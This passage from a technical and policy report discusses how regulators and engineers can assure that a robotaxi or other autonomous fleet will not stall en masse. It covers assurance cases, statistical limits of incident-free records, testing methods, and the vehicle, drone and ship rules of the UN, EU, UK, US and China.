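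Their criticism applies well to the four schemes here, none of which accounted for a stop command for thousands of cars. But the paper describes a method and some experience with one ferry, and has no comparison showing that officials who used the method made better decisions. Judging each argument directly requires an assessor with skill, time and independence. A small city authority may have none of these, and a company that wants to launch next month will tend to judge its own argument strong. The method also does not settle how much remaining doubt is acceptable when a dozen contracts each have a small gap.

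A fixed minimum and a modular analysis can offset each other's weaknesses. For the stop command, the official could require CAL3 rigour with an outside assessor, and use the contracts to identify which servers, accounts and parking assumptions the assessor must examine. HSE's criterion can then be one of several city-level constraints, without overriding the others.

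## Building and testing the assurance case

A required assurance level sets how hard an operator must look for weaknesses, but the operator still has to convince an official that its findings support its claims. Besides test reports, it needs an assurance case that explains which claim each report supports and what follows if the report is wrong. The imaginary operator of 1,000 robotaxis can illustrate how engineers build such a case.

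### The parts of a case

The case begins with a top claim, such as "No single fault or intrusion stops more than 5% of the fleet." The engineers state its context, including the city, the software version and the kinds of attacker they considered. They divide the claim into sub-claims, and keep dividing until evidence can support each one directly. At every division, they give an argument for why the sub-claims together establish the claim above them.

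The sub-claims in this argument often make the claim likely without guaranteeing it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter framework in which the claim must be true if all its sub-claims are. Suppose the engineers show that three kinds of failure can't stop more than 50 cars. The claim follows only if no other kind of failure can. They therefore need a side claim, "these are the only ways to stop many cars at once", with its own evidence. Until they have that evidence, the side claim stays in the case, visibly unsupported.

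*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also lists defeaters among the building blocks of such a case. A defeater is a reason why a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence could be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is too weak or irrelevant, and rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. If the test report describes last year's software, that undercuts the claim, while a log showing 300 cars stopping together last March rebuts it.

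### SACE, UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out an eight-stage process. Developers define where the machine will operate, look for hazardous scenarios there, decide how the machine must behave in them, and carry these requirements down through the design. They also plan for failures and for the machine leaving its intended surroundings, and verify the result. Each stage ends with an argument pattern that developers fill in with their own evidence.

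The method is good at finding hazards in ordinary decisions. In one example, the analyst tabulates whether an object is really in a robot's path, what the robot believes and what it does. Stopping and waiting counts as a possible obstruction hazard even when the object is real. An analyst drawing up the same table for a robotaxi at an unlit traffic signal would have had to ask how long the car may wait there.

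SACE covers a single machine up to its deployment, so it excludes a fleet's shared servers and any changes after launch. None of its stages deals with attackers. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) fill part of this gap in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), a British–Japanese project. They advise developers to set resilience requirements first for the whole service, including its cloud systems, and then for each vehicle and component. They also recommend a security-informed hazard analysis, to be repeated whenever a safety-related part changes or new information about threats appears.

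UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for the content of a safety case. It has long lists of topics, including maintenance and the people around the machine, and developers must address each topic or explain why they left it out. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements after launch to test whether the claims still hold. It doesn't set a minimum level of safety. For security, it mainly requires a plan and leaves the methods to other standards.

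Assurance 2.0 has no such list of topics. It is a way of arguing that works for any property, and it treats attacks as defeaters. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) gives an example ("anquan" is Chinese for both safety and security). A safety case claims that an automated vehicle has mitigations for all identified hazardous scenarios, and a security threat defeats that claim. For instance, an attacker who can switch off one mitigation would defeat the claim even if the list of scenarios is complete.

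The three fit together fairly well. A robotaxi operator could find its hazards with SACE, check its coverage against UL 4600 and record its doubts as Assurance 2.0 recommends. The operator would still have to get the security content from elsewhere, such as the threat analysis for road vehicles or PAS 11281, which TIGARS recommends.

### One claim worked through

The operator's top claim is that no single fault or intrusion stops more than 5% of the fleet. Testing this claim requires precise terms, so the engineers use California's 120-second definition of a stoppage. Five per cent is 50 cars, so they divide the fleet into 20 groups of 50.

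The engineers also have to decide whether their claim covers faults that start outside the company. They include these faults because the one that stalled Waymo's cars in San Francisco began in a substation. A claim about only the company's own equipment could have been true that evening while cars blocked the streets.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Separate servers: each group takes commands only from its own server, with its own accounts and keys | A trial that shuts down one server and counts the cars affected; testers who start with control of one server and try to reach another | All 20 servers share a log-in service, or run the same flawed software |
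| Staggered updates: a new version goes to one group, and to the rest only after a day without trouble | Release records; a trial with a deliberately faulty version | The fault appears only after every car has the version |
| Local fallback: a car that loses its server, its network and its agents leaves the traffic lane and parks | Drills in which engineers disconnect cars on the road; simulation of a whole district | The drills took place where the traffic signals worked |
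| Remote staff for a surge: agents answer within two minutes even if 300 cars ask at once | Load tests; records of how fast reserve staff log in | The event that causes the surge also keeps staff from working |

The shared log-in service is a rebutting defeater. If one service admits staff to all 20 servers, the servers aren't separate and the company has to change the design. Identical software is harder to deal with, since writing 20 different versions is unrealistic. The company could argue instead that it would notice an intruder in one server and isolate the other 19 in time. It would then have to set a time limit, such as two hours, and test whether the staff on duty at 3 a.m. can meet it.

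An update can bypass staging. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Customers could delay new versions of CrowdStrike's program, but not this kind of file. An official should therefore ask whether the operator also staggers updates to maps, settings and security certificates. If every car's certificate expires on the same date, the whole fleet can stop without any update. This possibility defeats the side claim that the four protections cover every route to a mass stoppage, and the engineers would have to add a fifth sub-claim about expiry dates.

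For the fallback drills, the question is how much a pass is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. One popular measure of its weight is

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

where e is the evidence, c is the claim and ¬c means that the claim is false. A car that freezes only at dark signals will pass drills at lit junctions almost as often as a sound car does. With probabilities of 0.95 for a sound car and 0.90 for a faulty one, the weight is 0.05 ÷ 1.85, or about 0.03. If the company switches off the signals for its drills, a faulty car might pass only 10% of the time, and the weight rises to 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend exact figures in most cases, because the probabilities are human judgements. Asking whether the company would have seen the same result anyway is useful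 without any figures.

The staffing claim is easier to check. At Waymo's ratio of one agent to 43 cars, this operator would have about 23 agents. If each request takes 30 seconds, 300 requests are 9,000 seconds of work, and the operator needs 75 agents to finish them within two minutes. If each request takes a full minute because the junction is dark, it needs 150. The company must therefore show where it would find at least 52 more agents on a Saturday evening, and that they would still have electricity and a connection.

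Either of these last two protections could keep the streets clear in a blackout, but the company can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail, because cars whose fallback has failed flood the agents with requests. If each protection fails in one blackout in ten, both could fail together in close to one in ten, not one in a hundred. TIGARS advises developers not to assume that failures are independent, and to base their estimates of the correlation on experimental data where possible.

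*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the choice of top claim can also be uncertain. In a fleet of 20,000 cars, a 5% limit would be 1,000 cars, as many as this operator has today. Fifty cars can also block ten junctions if they stop in the wrong places. An official might prefer a limit of 50 cars however large the fleet becomes, with no more than ten in any one district.

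### How much an uneventful record proves

Operators often present a record without incidents as evidence. If events happen at random at a steady rate λ, the probability of seeing none over an exposure T is e^(−λT). This probability falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so after a period with no events

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ exposure

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. TIGARS quotes RAND's conclusion that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety".

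That timescale is now out of date. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, a fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. If each car drove as far as in February, the roughly 4,000 cars that Waymo had by October would take a year, and 20,000 cars would take ten weeks.

The mileage is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. A single death, even one that another driver caused, raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A stricter benchmark also raises it. TIGARS gives a human rate of two to three deaths per billion miles, far below RAND's figure, and showing that driverless cars match it would take 1 to 1.5 billion miles without a death. The test can only show that driverless cars are no worse than the benchmark. Estimating their actual death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which at the American rate means 8.8 billion miles,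 or over 30 years of driving for 4,000 cars.

Software updates weaken the evidence further. If an operator that drives four million miles a week changes its software every month, each version covers about 17 million miles. Even if no one dies, those miles show only that the version's rate is below about 17 deaths per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate RAND used. To count the older miles, the operator has to argue that the new version drives at least as safely as the old one. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of the same problem, in which a company had checked its method of judging test results against the previous version of a system, and the requirements had since changed a little. They conclude that, without more information, this evidence has no value.

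The rule is much harder to satisfy for outages that stop the whole fleet. To show that these occur less than once in ten years, an operator needs about 30 years (3 ÷ 0.1) without one. A larger fleet doesn't shorten the wait, because 20,000 cars on one server for a year give only one year of evidence about that server. Ten operators could pool three years each, but only if their systems were alike and didn't share a supplier that could stop them all. If a single outage occurs, the requirement rises to 47 years.

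An operator can test its response to server outages in 30 drills instead of waiting through 30 years of operation. Suppose the servers fail about once a year, and the fleet stalls only if the cars' local fallback also fails. To keep fleet-wide stoppages below one in ten years, the fallback must fail in fewer than one in ten outages. If it never fails in 30 independent drills, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ 30, or one in ten.

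The drills have to resemble real outages and differ from one another, though. Thirty drills under the same quiet conditions provide little more evidence than one. In the earthquake from the previous section, the fleet was allowed to fail at most once in 100 times, so it would need about 300 successful drills in earthquake conditions, which nobody can arrange outside a simulation.

### What to use against attackers

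This statistical rule doesn't work for attacks, which don't come at a steady rate. An attacker may spend a year preparing while the operator records no incidents, and a fleet becomes a more attractive target as it grows. The drills are still useful, because a car that can park without its server can do so whether the server caught fire or an intruder switched it off. Beyond the drills, the operator needs evidence about what an attacker could do.

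In a penetration test, the company hires specialists to try to break in. A successful break-in proves there is a weakness, but if the testers fail, the company has learned only that these people didn't find a way in with this budget and these rules. The terms of the test therefore matter as much as the result. For the 5% claim, the testers should start with a stolen staff account and try to stop more than 50 cars.

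Two teams that search for flaws independently can give a rough estimate of how many remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds eight flaws, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its six are probably about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 12. The teams have found ten between them, leaving about two. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws.

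In fault injection, engineers cause faults on purpose, for example by cutting a server's power, delaying messages, feeding a sensor false data or giving the release process a bad update. This shows how the system behaves after an attacker has compromised one part, and it can reveal connections between parts that the system's diagrams omit. But engineers inject only the faults they think of, usually one at a time, while an attacker may combine several.

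Formal proof uses mathematics to show that a model of a program always has a stated property. It suits small components, such as the module in each car that checks updates. Engineers might prove that this module never accepts an update whose signature names a different group. The proof covers every possible message, including attacks not yet invented, while tests can cover only some. It does not protect against someone who has stolen the right signing key. Hawkins and colleagues add that the model may differ from the real system, and recommend combining proof with testing.

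Most learned components can't be verified with this kind of proof. Researchers can sometimes prove that slightly altering a particular picture won't change how the software classifies it, but TIGARS objects that this doesn't show that the whole system is robust. For example, it doesn't show that a car will recognise a pedestrian it has never seen. Some vision software may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety. Testing can't provide the missing assurance either. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that a typical target for critical computer systems is less than one failure in a billion demands. By the rule above, demonstrating this would take three billion tests without a failure. They recommend surrounding learned components with simpler ones that engineers understand well enough to assure.

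**Exercises with emergency services.** Only an exercise can test the city's side of the plan. The operator parks 50 cars across a closed set of streets, dispatchers call the hotline as they would during a fire, and firefighters practise moving a car. The organisers record how long each dispatcher waits for a person to answer. During San Francisco's blackout, that wait reached 53 minutes. An exercise announced weeks ahead mainly shows how people perform when they are ready. A surprise call to the hotline on a Saturday night takes little effort and reveals more about ordinary staffing. Neither reproduces a disaster that disrupts the dispatchers, the operator's agents and the roads at once.

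### How far to trust a simulation

Engineers can simulate events too dangerous or too rare to test on a street, including a district full of stalled cars, but the results are more reliable the more closely the simulation resembles the real system. The TIGARS team tested this on a self-driving golf cart that used cameras, a laser scanner and an image-recognition program to adjust its speed. They ran it in an entirely virtual world and then in a laboratory, where the real cart drove on rollers in front of printed panels.

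In the virtual tests, the simulated laser scanner was so slow that the team used only the part of its view directly ahead. The computer processed about 57 seconds of data in each minute, so a ten-minute test would have ended about 30 seconds behind. Delays also varied between runs, and the team could not repeat a test exactly. If an updated version gives a different result, the engineers therefore can't be sure that the new software caused it.

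Laboratory tests exposed problems that never appeared in the virtual world. The program often mistook a picture of a car on a white panel for a bed, and some nearby equipment for a fridge. The laser scanner was supposed to cover the cameras' blind spot but missed obstacles there. After a single brake command, the cart could not speed up again until it had stopped completely, so one false reading was enough to halt it, and a fleet with the same flaw would stall easily.

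Some of these faults came from the laboratory itself, since real cars don't have white borders. Bloomfield and colleagues still considered the small-scale tests worthwhile, because they showed where the real equipment differed from what the simulation assumed. The study covered one golf cart at an early stage of development, so the results don't show how accurate a modern robotaxi simulator is. But they do give an official reason to ask the operator whether it can repeat a run exactly and which faults it has found on the road that its simulator missed.

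*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) notes that SACE encourages simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it. In the paper's tool, one language model proposes unusual scenarios, another criticises them, and each simulation's results guide the next proposal. The paper reports that the tool found more hazards than the methods it was compared with. Such a tool is most useful for finding failures, which engineers can then check on a real machine. A long series of passes is weaker evidence, because the simulator may lack the feature that would have caused a failure.

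### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

Critics, including Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, object that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to believe it. Their best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In 2009, an inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case rested on the assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and left many hazards unresolved. The project's independent adviser failed to stop this.

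Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against this danger, but note that they usually review only now and then, and mostly towards the end, when the design is expensive to change. They therefore want developers to look for defeaters from the start and to consider a countercase, which is an argument that the top claim is false. Here, the countercase would be that one fault or intrusion can stop more than 50 cars. This is easier to show than the top claim, because a single working example, such as the shared expiry date, is enough.

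They support these measures with reasoning rather than an experiment, and there is little direct evidence that cases with independent challenge lead to safer systems. Security research offers some indirect support, since outsiders found flaws in the Jeep and in Unitree's robots that the manufacturers had missed or left in place. This sample is biased, though, because companies rarely publish flaws their own staff find. After San Francisco's blackout, an assessor who relied only on Waymo's data would have missed at least half of the cars that first responders had moved.

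The Nimrod case suggests that reviewers need more than formal independence. SACE says high-risk systems may need design reviewers from a different organisation. Those reviewers also need access to the logs, enough time, and a contract that pays them the same whatever they conclude. An official can ask which defeaters they raised and what the company changed as a result.

Some engineers want to express the remaining doubt as a number. Suppose a case depends on 20 pieces of evidence, and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, multiplying gives only 36% confidence in the whole case. If they all have the same source, confidence could be close to 95%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby offer a method for such calculations but attach little significance to the absolute values for higher-level claims and would use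 them only for comparisons.

Their own standard for accepting a case is that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". Developers must know what doubts remain, examine them and openly decide to accept them, but they don't need certainty. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) are similarly cautious about autonomous systems that use AI. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 symposium, they expect that even combining improved methods will only narrow the gaps in assurance, so some uncertainty will always remain.

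The remaining doubts about the 5% claim would include the identical software on the 20 servers and the earthquake that no drill can reproduce. If the operator's case lists neither, the official should send it back.

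## What the law requires before deployment

An official needs legal authority to send back a weak assurance case. Most of the relevant laws regulate vehicles, aircraft or ships individually, so power over a whole fleet often comes from a less obvious source, such as a taxi permit.

The newest rules are for road vehicles. On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted the first international rules on fully driverless cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two closely matching texts because countries follow two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, the UK and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that the United States, Canada and China have joined.

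### Type approval and self-certification

Most members of the 1958 agreement use type approval, in which an authority examines the design and the evidence before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle. Other members that apply the same regulation accept the authority's decision. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the standards and the government intervenes later if the declaration was wrong. The June texts fit both systems. Under No. 185 an approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case, while under No. 26 a designated assessor may do so, depending on the country, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

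Neither text binds manufacturers yet. No. 185 was still a draft in the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of the members object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. A member that doesn't object can still announce that it won't apply No. 185. No. 26 has effect only through national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and a country that decides it can't do so must give its reasons in writing.

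The official guidance on how to read both texts is also unfinished, so the version described below is a draft. WP.29 could adopt it in March 2027, according to the *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN vehicle documents.

### What a manufacturer must show

No. 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light vehicles, but not tractors or sprayers. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, one of the main requirements listed by UN News (2026). Like Tesla's cybersecurity certificate, a successful audit is only indirect evidence about a particular car.

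The safety case has the same structure as the assurance case in the previous section. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes a mix of track tests, road tests and simulation. The manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible, and the authority may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Under the draft guidance, assessors can run their own tests inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. An assessor could therefore test a car at a junction where the traffic lights are out, even if the manufacturer had excluded power cuts from those conditions.

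The standard requires an automated driving system (ADS) to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical target for either, and requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" are qualitative. Manufacturers must explain how they apply the comparison with a human driver, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal that no single approach be presumed better than another. A manufacturer could therefore argue for either of the two human death rates quoted earlier, RAND's 10.9 per billion miles or the two to three given in TIGARS, which differ by a factor of about four or five.

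According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests. That is sensible for a machine that will meet situations nobody listed, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor's skill. For example, drafters removed references to statistical methods from the guidance on testing a car's fallback response. The revised wording only encourages the manufacturer to explain which scenarios it chose and how many. An assessor can still ask for a statistical justification, and should, because thirty successful tests support a much stronger claim than three.

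Driving systems built as a single AI model are harder to assess in this way. At a meeting in October 2026, Japan proposed to start identifying the problems these systems raise, including the difficulty of reproducing a failure or finding its cause (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Any specific requirements would come later.

### Cybersecurity and software updates

Two older regulations cover security. One is UN Regulation No. 155, which requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system that an authority audits and certifies for up to three years. The authority then examines each vehicle type to check that the manufacturer has assessed the risks, put protections in place and tested them. Most manufacturers assess the risks with the threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, which does not account for fleet size, so the evidence they give the authority does not account for it either.

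UN Regulation No. 155 comes closer than any other UN vehicle rule to addressing a stalled fleet. An annex lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, including an attack that stops a back-end server from providing services that vehicles rely on. The protection it lists for this threat is a way to recover from an outage if the server is critical. An authority can therefore ask a robotaxi company how it would restore a failed server. But the annex does not grade threats by the number of cars affected. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex also defines cybersecurity as a condition in which "road vehicles and their functions are protected", which leaves out the streets around the vehicles.

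The duties under No. 155 continue after a manufacturer stops producing a model. Germany has asked what happens if the manufacturer goes out of business (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This matters because many robotaxi companies are young and their cars depend on them every day.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates from tampering, keep track of which version each vehicle runs, and work out whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. When an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This protects against an interrupted installation but not against a faulty update that installs correctly, like the CrowdStrike file. No. 156 doesn't require manufacturers to release updates in stages. It covers tractors and farm trailers,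 which No. 155 leaves out.

No. 185 is meant to work alongside both regulations, but the links between them are still changing. One proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make any identified threat to a safety-relevant control unit (one of the car's computers) reportable and delete the entry "ADS control channel manipulated". If an intruder then used a stolen staff account to send a genuine-looking stop command to 1,000 cars, every control unit would work correctly, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report under the control-unit entry.

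### Rules for one car, applied to a thousand

The June texts do contain a rule about blocked roads, paragraph 6.1.2.3 of No. 185, which concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic. A British proposal for the guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), clarifies that normal driving doesn't breach the rule merely because other drivers have to adapt, as when a car slows for a traffic light. A car that stands at a dark junction for ten minutes probably would breach it. But the examples all concern a single car, and a manufacturer could meet such a requirement without showing what happens when 50 of its cars stop in the same few streets.

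The governments' plans for a second phase are better evidence of what the first one doesn't adequately cover. In spring 2026 the drafting group listed remote assistance and connectivity among the topics the original versions don't address. In October the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures and splitting duties between vehicle manufacturers and operators. Britain suggested developing requirements for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

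Of the two proposals on failures, the British one would be more useful before deployment. It would produce evidence that a car can clear a junction without an answer, an ability that limits a mass stoppage from any cause. A recovery plan helps only after cars have stopped in the road. The group plans to do this work from 2026 to 2028 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and large fleets will be on the streets before it finishes.

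Emergency services have only partial protection. The draft guidance requires a driving system to have strategies for detecting and following instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic, including instructions to move out of the way. The manufacturer may rely on remote staff for this, or let the officer drive the car. Remote staff were the bottleneck during San Francisco's blackout, so a strategy that depends on them can satisfy the guidance and still fail in a similar emergency.

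The reporting rules have a similar gap. A manufacturer must report a car that fails to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a safe stop, when it needs to. SAE, the engineering society behind the levels of driving automation, pointed out in April 2026 that the text doesn't require a report when the car reaches that condition in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer might therefore not have to report a car that stops across a fire engine's path. The text also doesn't define an unsafe stopping place.

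GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) records that an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts replied that the draft already lists animal behaviour in the same detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later session. Under the draft, cars therefore have to cope with animals on the road, but the risk standard, as summarised in the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, refers only to occupants and other road users, which leaves out people affected indirectly, such as a patient at home waiting for an ambulance.

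### The European Union

The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. The manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable risks to "vehicle occupants and other road users" (EUR-Lex), a phrase that again leaves out the patient. As first adopted, the rules applied only to small series, which for passenger cars meant at most 1,500 of one type a year. The imaginary operator could have bought its whole fleet of 1,000 within that limit, while a fleet of 20,000 would have taken more than 13 years. The limit slowed the spread of an unproven design but did not prevent an operator from putting a full year's 1,500 cars in one city. Member states still decide where and how a driverless service may run.

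The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital parts, covers only some autonomous systems. It excludes vehicles covered by EU type-approval law, aviation products certified under EU aviation law, and marine equipment that has its own directive. It therefore doesn't apply to a robotaxi, though it generally applies to a connected crop sprayer. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and the main duties start on 11 December 2027. One requirement is unusual because it concerns harm to others: a product must minimise its own negative effects on the availability of services that other devices and networks provide. For most products, the manufacturer assesses its own compliance.

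The AI Act leaves vehicles, tractors, aircraft and marine equipment mainly to the laws of their own sectors. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it revises those laws. The Act applies directly to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water or electricity, such as a system that controls traffic signals. Whether a robotaxi company's dispatch service manages road traffic in this sense is unclear, and the company would surely argue that it manages only its own cars. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the start of the Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for uses like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so officials can't rely on those duties until then.

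The NIS2 Directive, a less familiar law on the security of important companies and services, comes closer to accounting for harm on the scale of a city. It requires organisations to choose protections in proportion to the risk, including the "societal and economic impact" of an incident. Its lists include carmakers and operators of intelligent transport systems, but whether a robotaxi company qualifies depends on how a national authority classifies it. The duty is continuing, so no one has to approve the company's analysis before it deploys its first car.

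The rules for farm machines protect the environment most clearly. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, keeps an existing requirement that makers of pesticide sprayers assess the risk of accidentally exposing the environment to pesticides. It also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. Together, these requirements give an official good grounds to ask about a corrupted dose map. The law goes further here than the planned farm machinery standard, which seems to cover only risks to the user. In most cases, though, the manufacturer does the assessment itself, and nobody independent reads it before sale.

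### The United Kingdom

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates responsibilities that the UN texts do not. One company is responsible for how the car drives. If no one on board is in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and handling problems during the journey. In San Francisco, one company handled both the driving and the remote support, but a British official could ask about each role separately and require evidence for each.

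The Act also aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make British roads safer overall. The second aim leaves some room to consider a fleet as a whole. A thousand cars that each drive well but together delay ambulances could arguably fail it, though nobody has tested this reading.

Cities' main influence is through passenger permits. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, and the national authority must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that the service is likely to affect. Either could ask for an exercise with 50 parked cars before agreeing. The government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and complete the scheme in the second half of 2027. The Act leaves the detailed security requirements to secondary rules.

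### The United States and California

No federal authority approves a robotaxi before it enters service. If the car has a steering wheel and pedals, the manufacturer certifies that it meets the ordinary safety standards and may then sell or use it. No federal standard covers automated driving or vehicle cybersecurity. A car without manual controls can conflict with standards that assume a driver, and its manufacturer may then apply for an exemption. The statute has long capped exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. Whether the cap applies therefore depends on whether the car has the usual equipment, which has little to do with how much harm the fleet could cause.

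NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters include remote assistance, emergency responders, safety cases and fleet operations, so the agency has recognised most of the topics that matter here. But companies can ignore guidance, and the United States may decide not to adopt No. 26 as law.

In California, two agencies can block deployment. The Department of Motor Vehicles licenses the vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service. Before deployment, the manufacturer must certify that its cars can detect and respond to cyberattacks, intrusions and false control commands in line with industry practice. This covers the threat in the stop-command example, but the certificate is again a manufacturer's claim with little evidence attached. The commission also requires a passenger safety plan, which, judging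 by its title, protects only the people who chose to ride.

A state law passed in 2024 requires companies, from July 2026, to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. When an official sends a message to avoid an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or stay out of it within two minutes. The two-minute rule is one of the few anywhere that applies to a fleet rather than a single car. But it covers what the company does during an emergency, and doesn't require proof beforehand that 200 cars could obey the message while traffic lights are out and the phone network is overloaded. The message also needs to be secure, because anyone who can forge one can redirect a fleet.

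### China

China's industry ministry controls which vehicle models may enter the market, and city governments decide where driverless services run. Mandatory national standards on vehicle cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496) have applied to new models since January 2026. They cover similar topics to No. 155 and No. 156 but specify more of the tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China told the UN experts its national regulation on automated driving builds on the draft of No. 26 and adds more detailed provisions.

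The most striking difference is in remote staffing. Guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in 2023 require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. The imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars would need 334 operators, compared with about 23 at Waymo's ratio. The surge of 300 requests in the previous section needed between 75 and 150 agents, so a company that followed the Chinese rule would have more than enough. But it would also have to pay them on ordinary days, which is probably why no company elsewhere volunteers for such a ratio.

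A staffing ratio is easy to inspect, but it addresses only one of the ways a whole fleet can stop. If a lost server or connection caused the Wuhan stoppage, operators who couldn't reach the cars would have been little help, however many there were.

### Drones and ships

Drone law comes closest to what a fleet needs, because for riskier flights the authority approves an operation in a particular place. In the EU, flights that are more than low-risk but don't require full certification need an authorisation from the national aviation authority, usually after a SORA assessment. Approval for a route over farmland doesn't carry over to a suburb. Member states can also close or restrict airspace for environmental reasons, so a nesting colony can have legal protection before anyone flies near it. SORA doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so authorities have to add security requirements separately.

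American regulators have gone further in basing requirements on fleet size. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules for drones that fly out of their operator's sight. A simple permit would cover up to 100 active drones for delivery or 25 for crop spraying. Larger fleets would need a certificate, which brings stricter oversight. These thresholds are crude and don't account for shared software, but they counter the objection that fleet size changes too often to base a requirement on. The FAA also reviews the environmental effects of delivery services, but it looks mainly at noise and disturbance from normal flights, not at what a hijacked fleet could do.

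Autonomous ships need permission from the state whose flag they fly and, in practice, from the ports and coastal states whose waters they use. The authority assesses each ship individually, together with its shore-based crew, its route and the weather and traffic limits it operates within. The evidence often comes from a classification society, a private body such as DNV that inspects ships. The International Maritime Organization plans a voluntary code for autonomous ships from 2026 and a mandatory one from 1 January 2032, so flag states will keep deciding case by case for several years.

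Shipping law connects cybersecurity to environmental protection better than road law does. The international safety management code for ships aims to protect the marine environment, among other objectives, and since 2021 the IMO has encouraged flag states to check that a company's safety management also covers cyber risks. Those risks include a false position signal that puts a tanker on a reef. Classification societies also require cyber protection on new ships ordered since July 2024. Small uncrewed survey boats often fall below the size limits for these rules, but they can still damage a reef or lose a battery in the water.

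### How the regimes compare

| Rules | Who judges before deployment | Evidence | Security standard | City-scale or environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN No. 185 | Approval authority | Audited management system, safety case, mixed tests | No. 155 and No. 156 | Disruption by a single car; nothing specific on a fleet or on nature |
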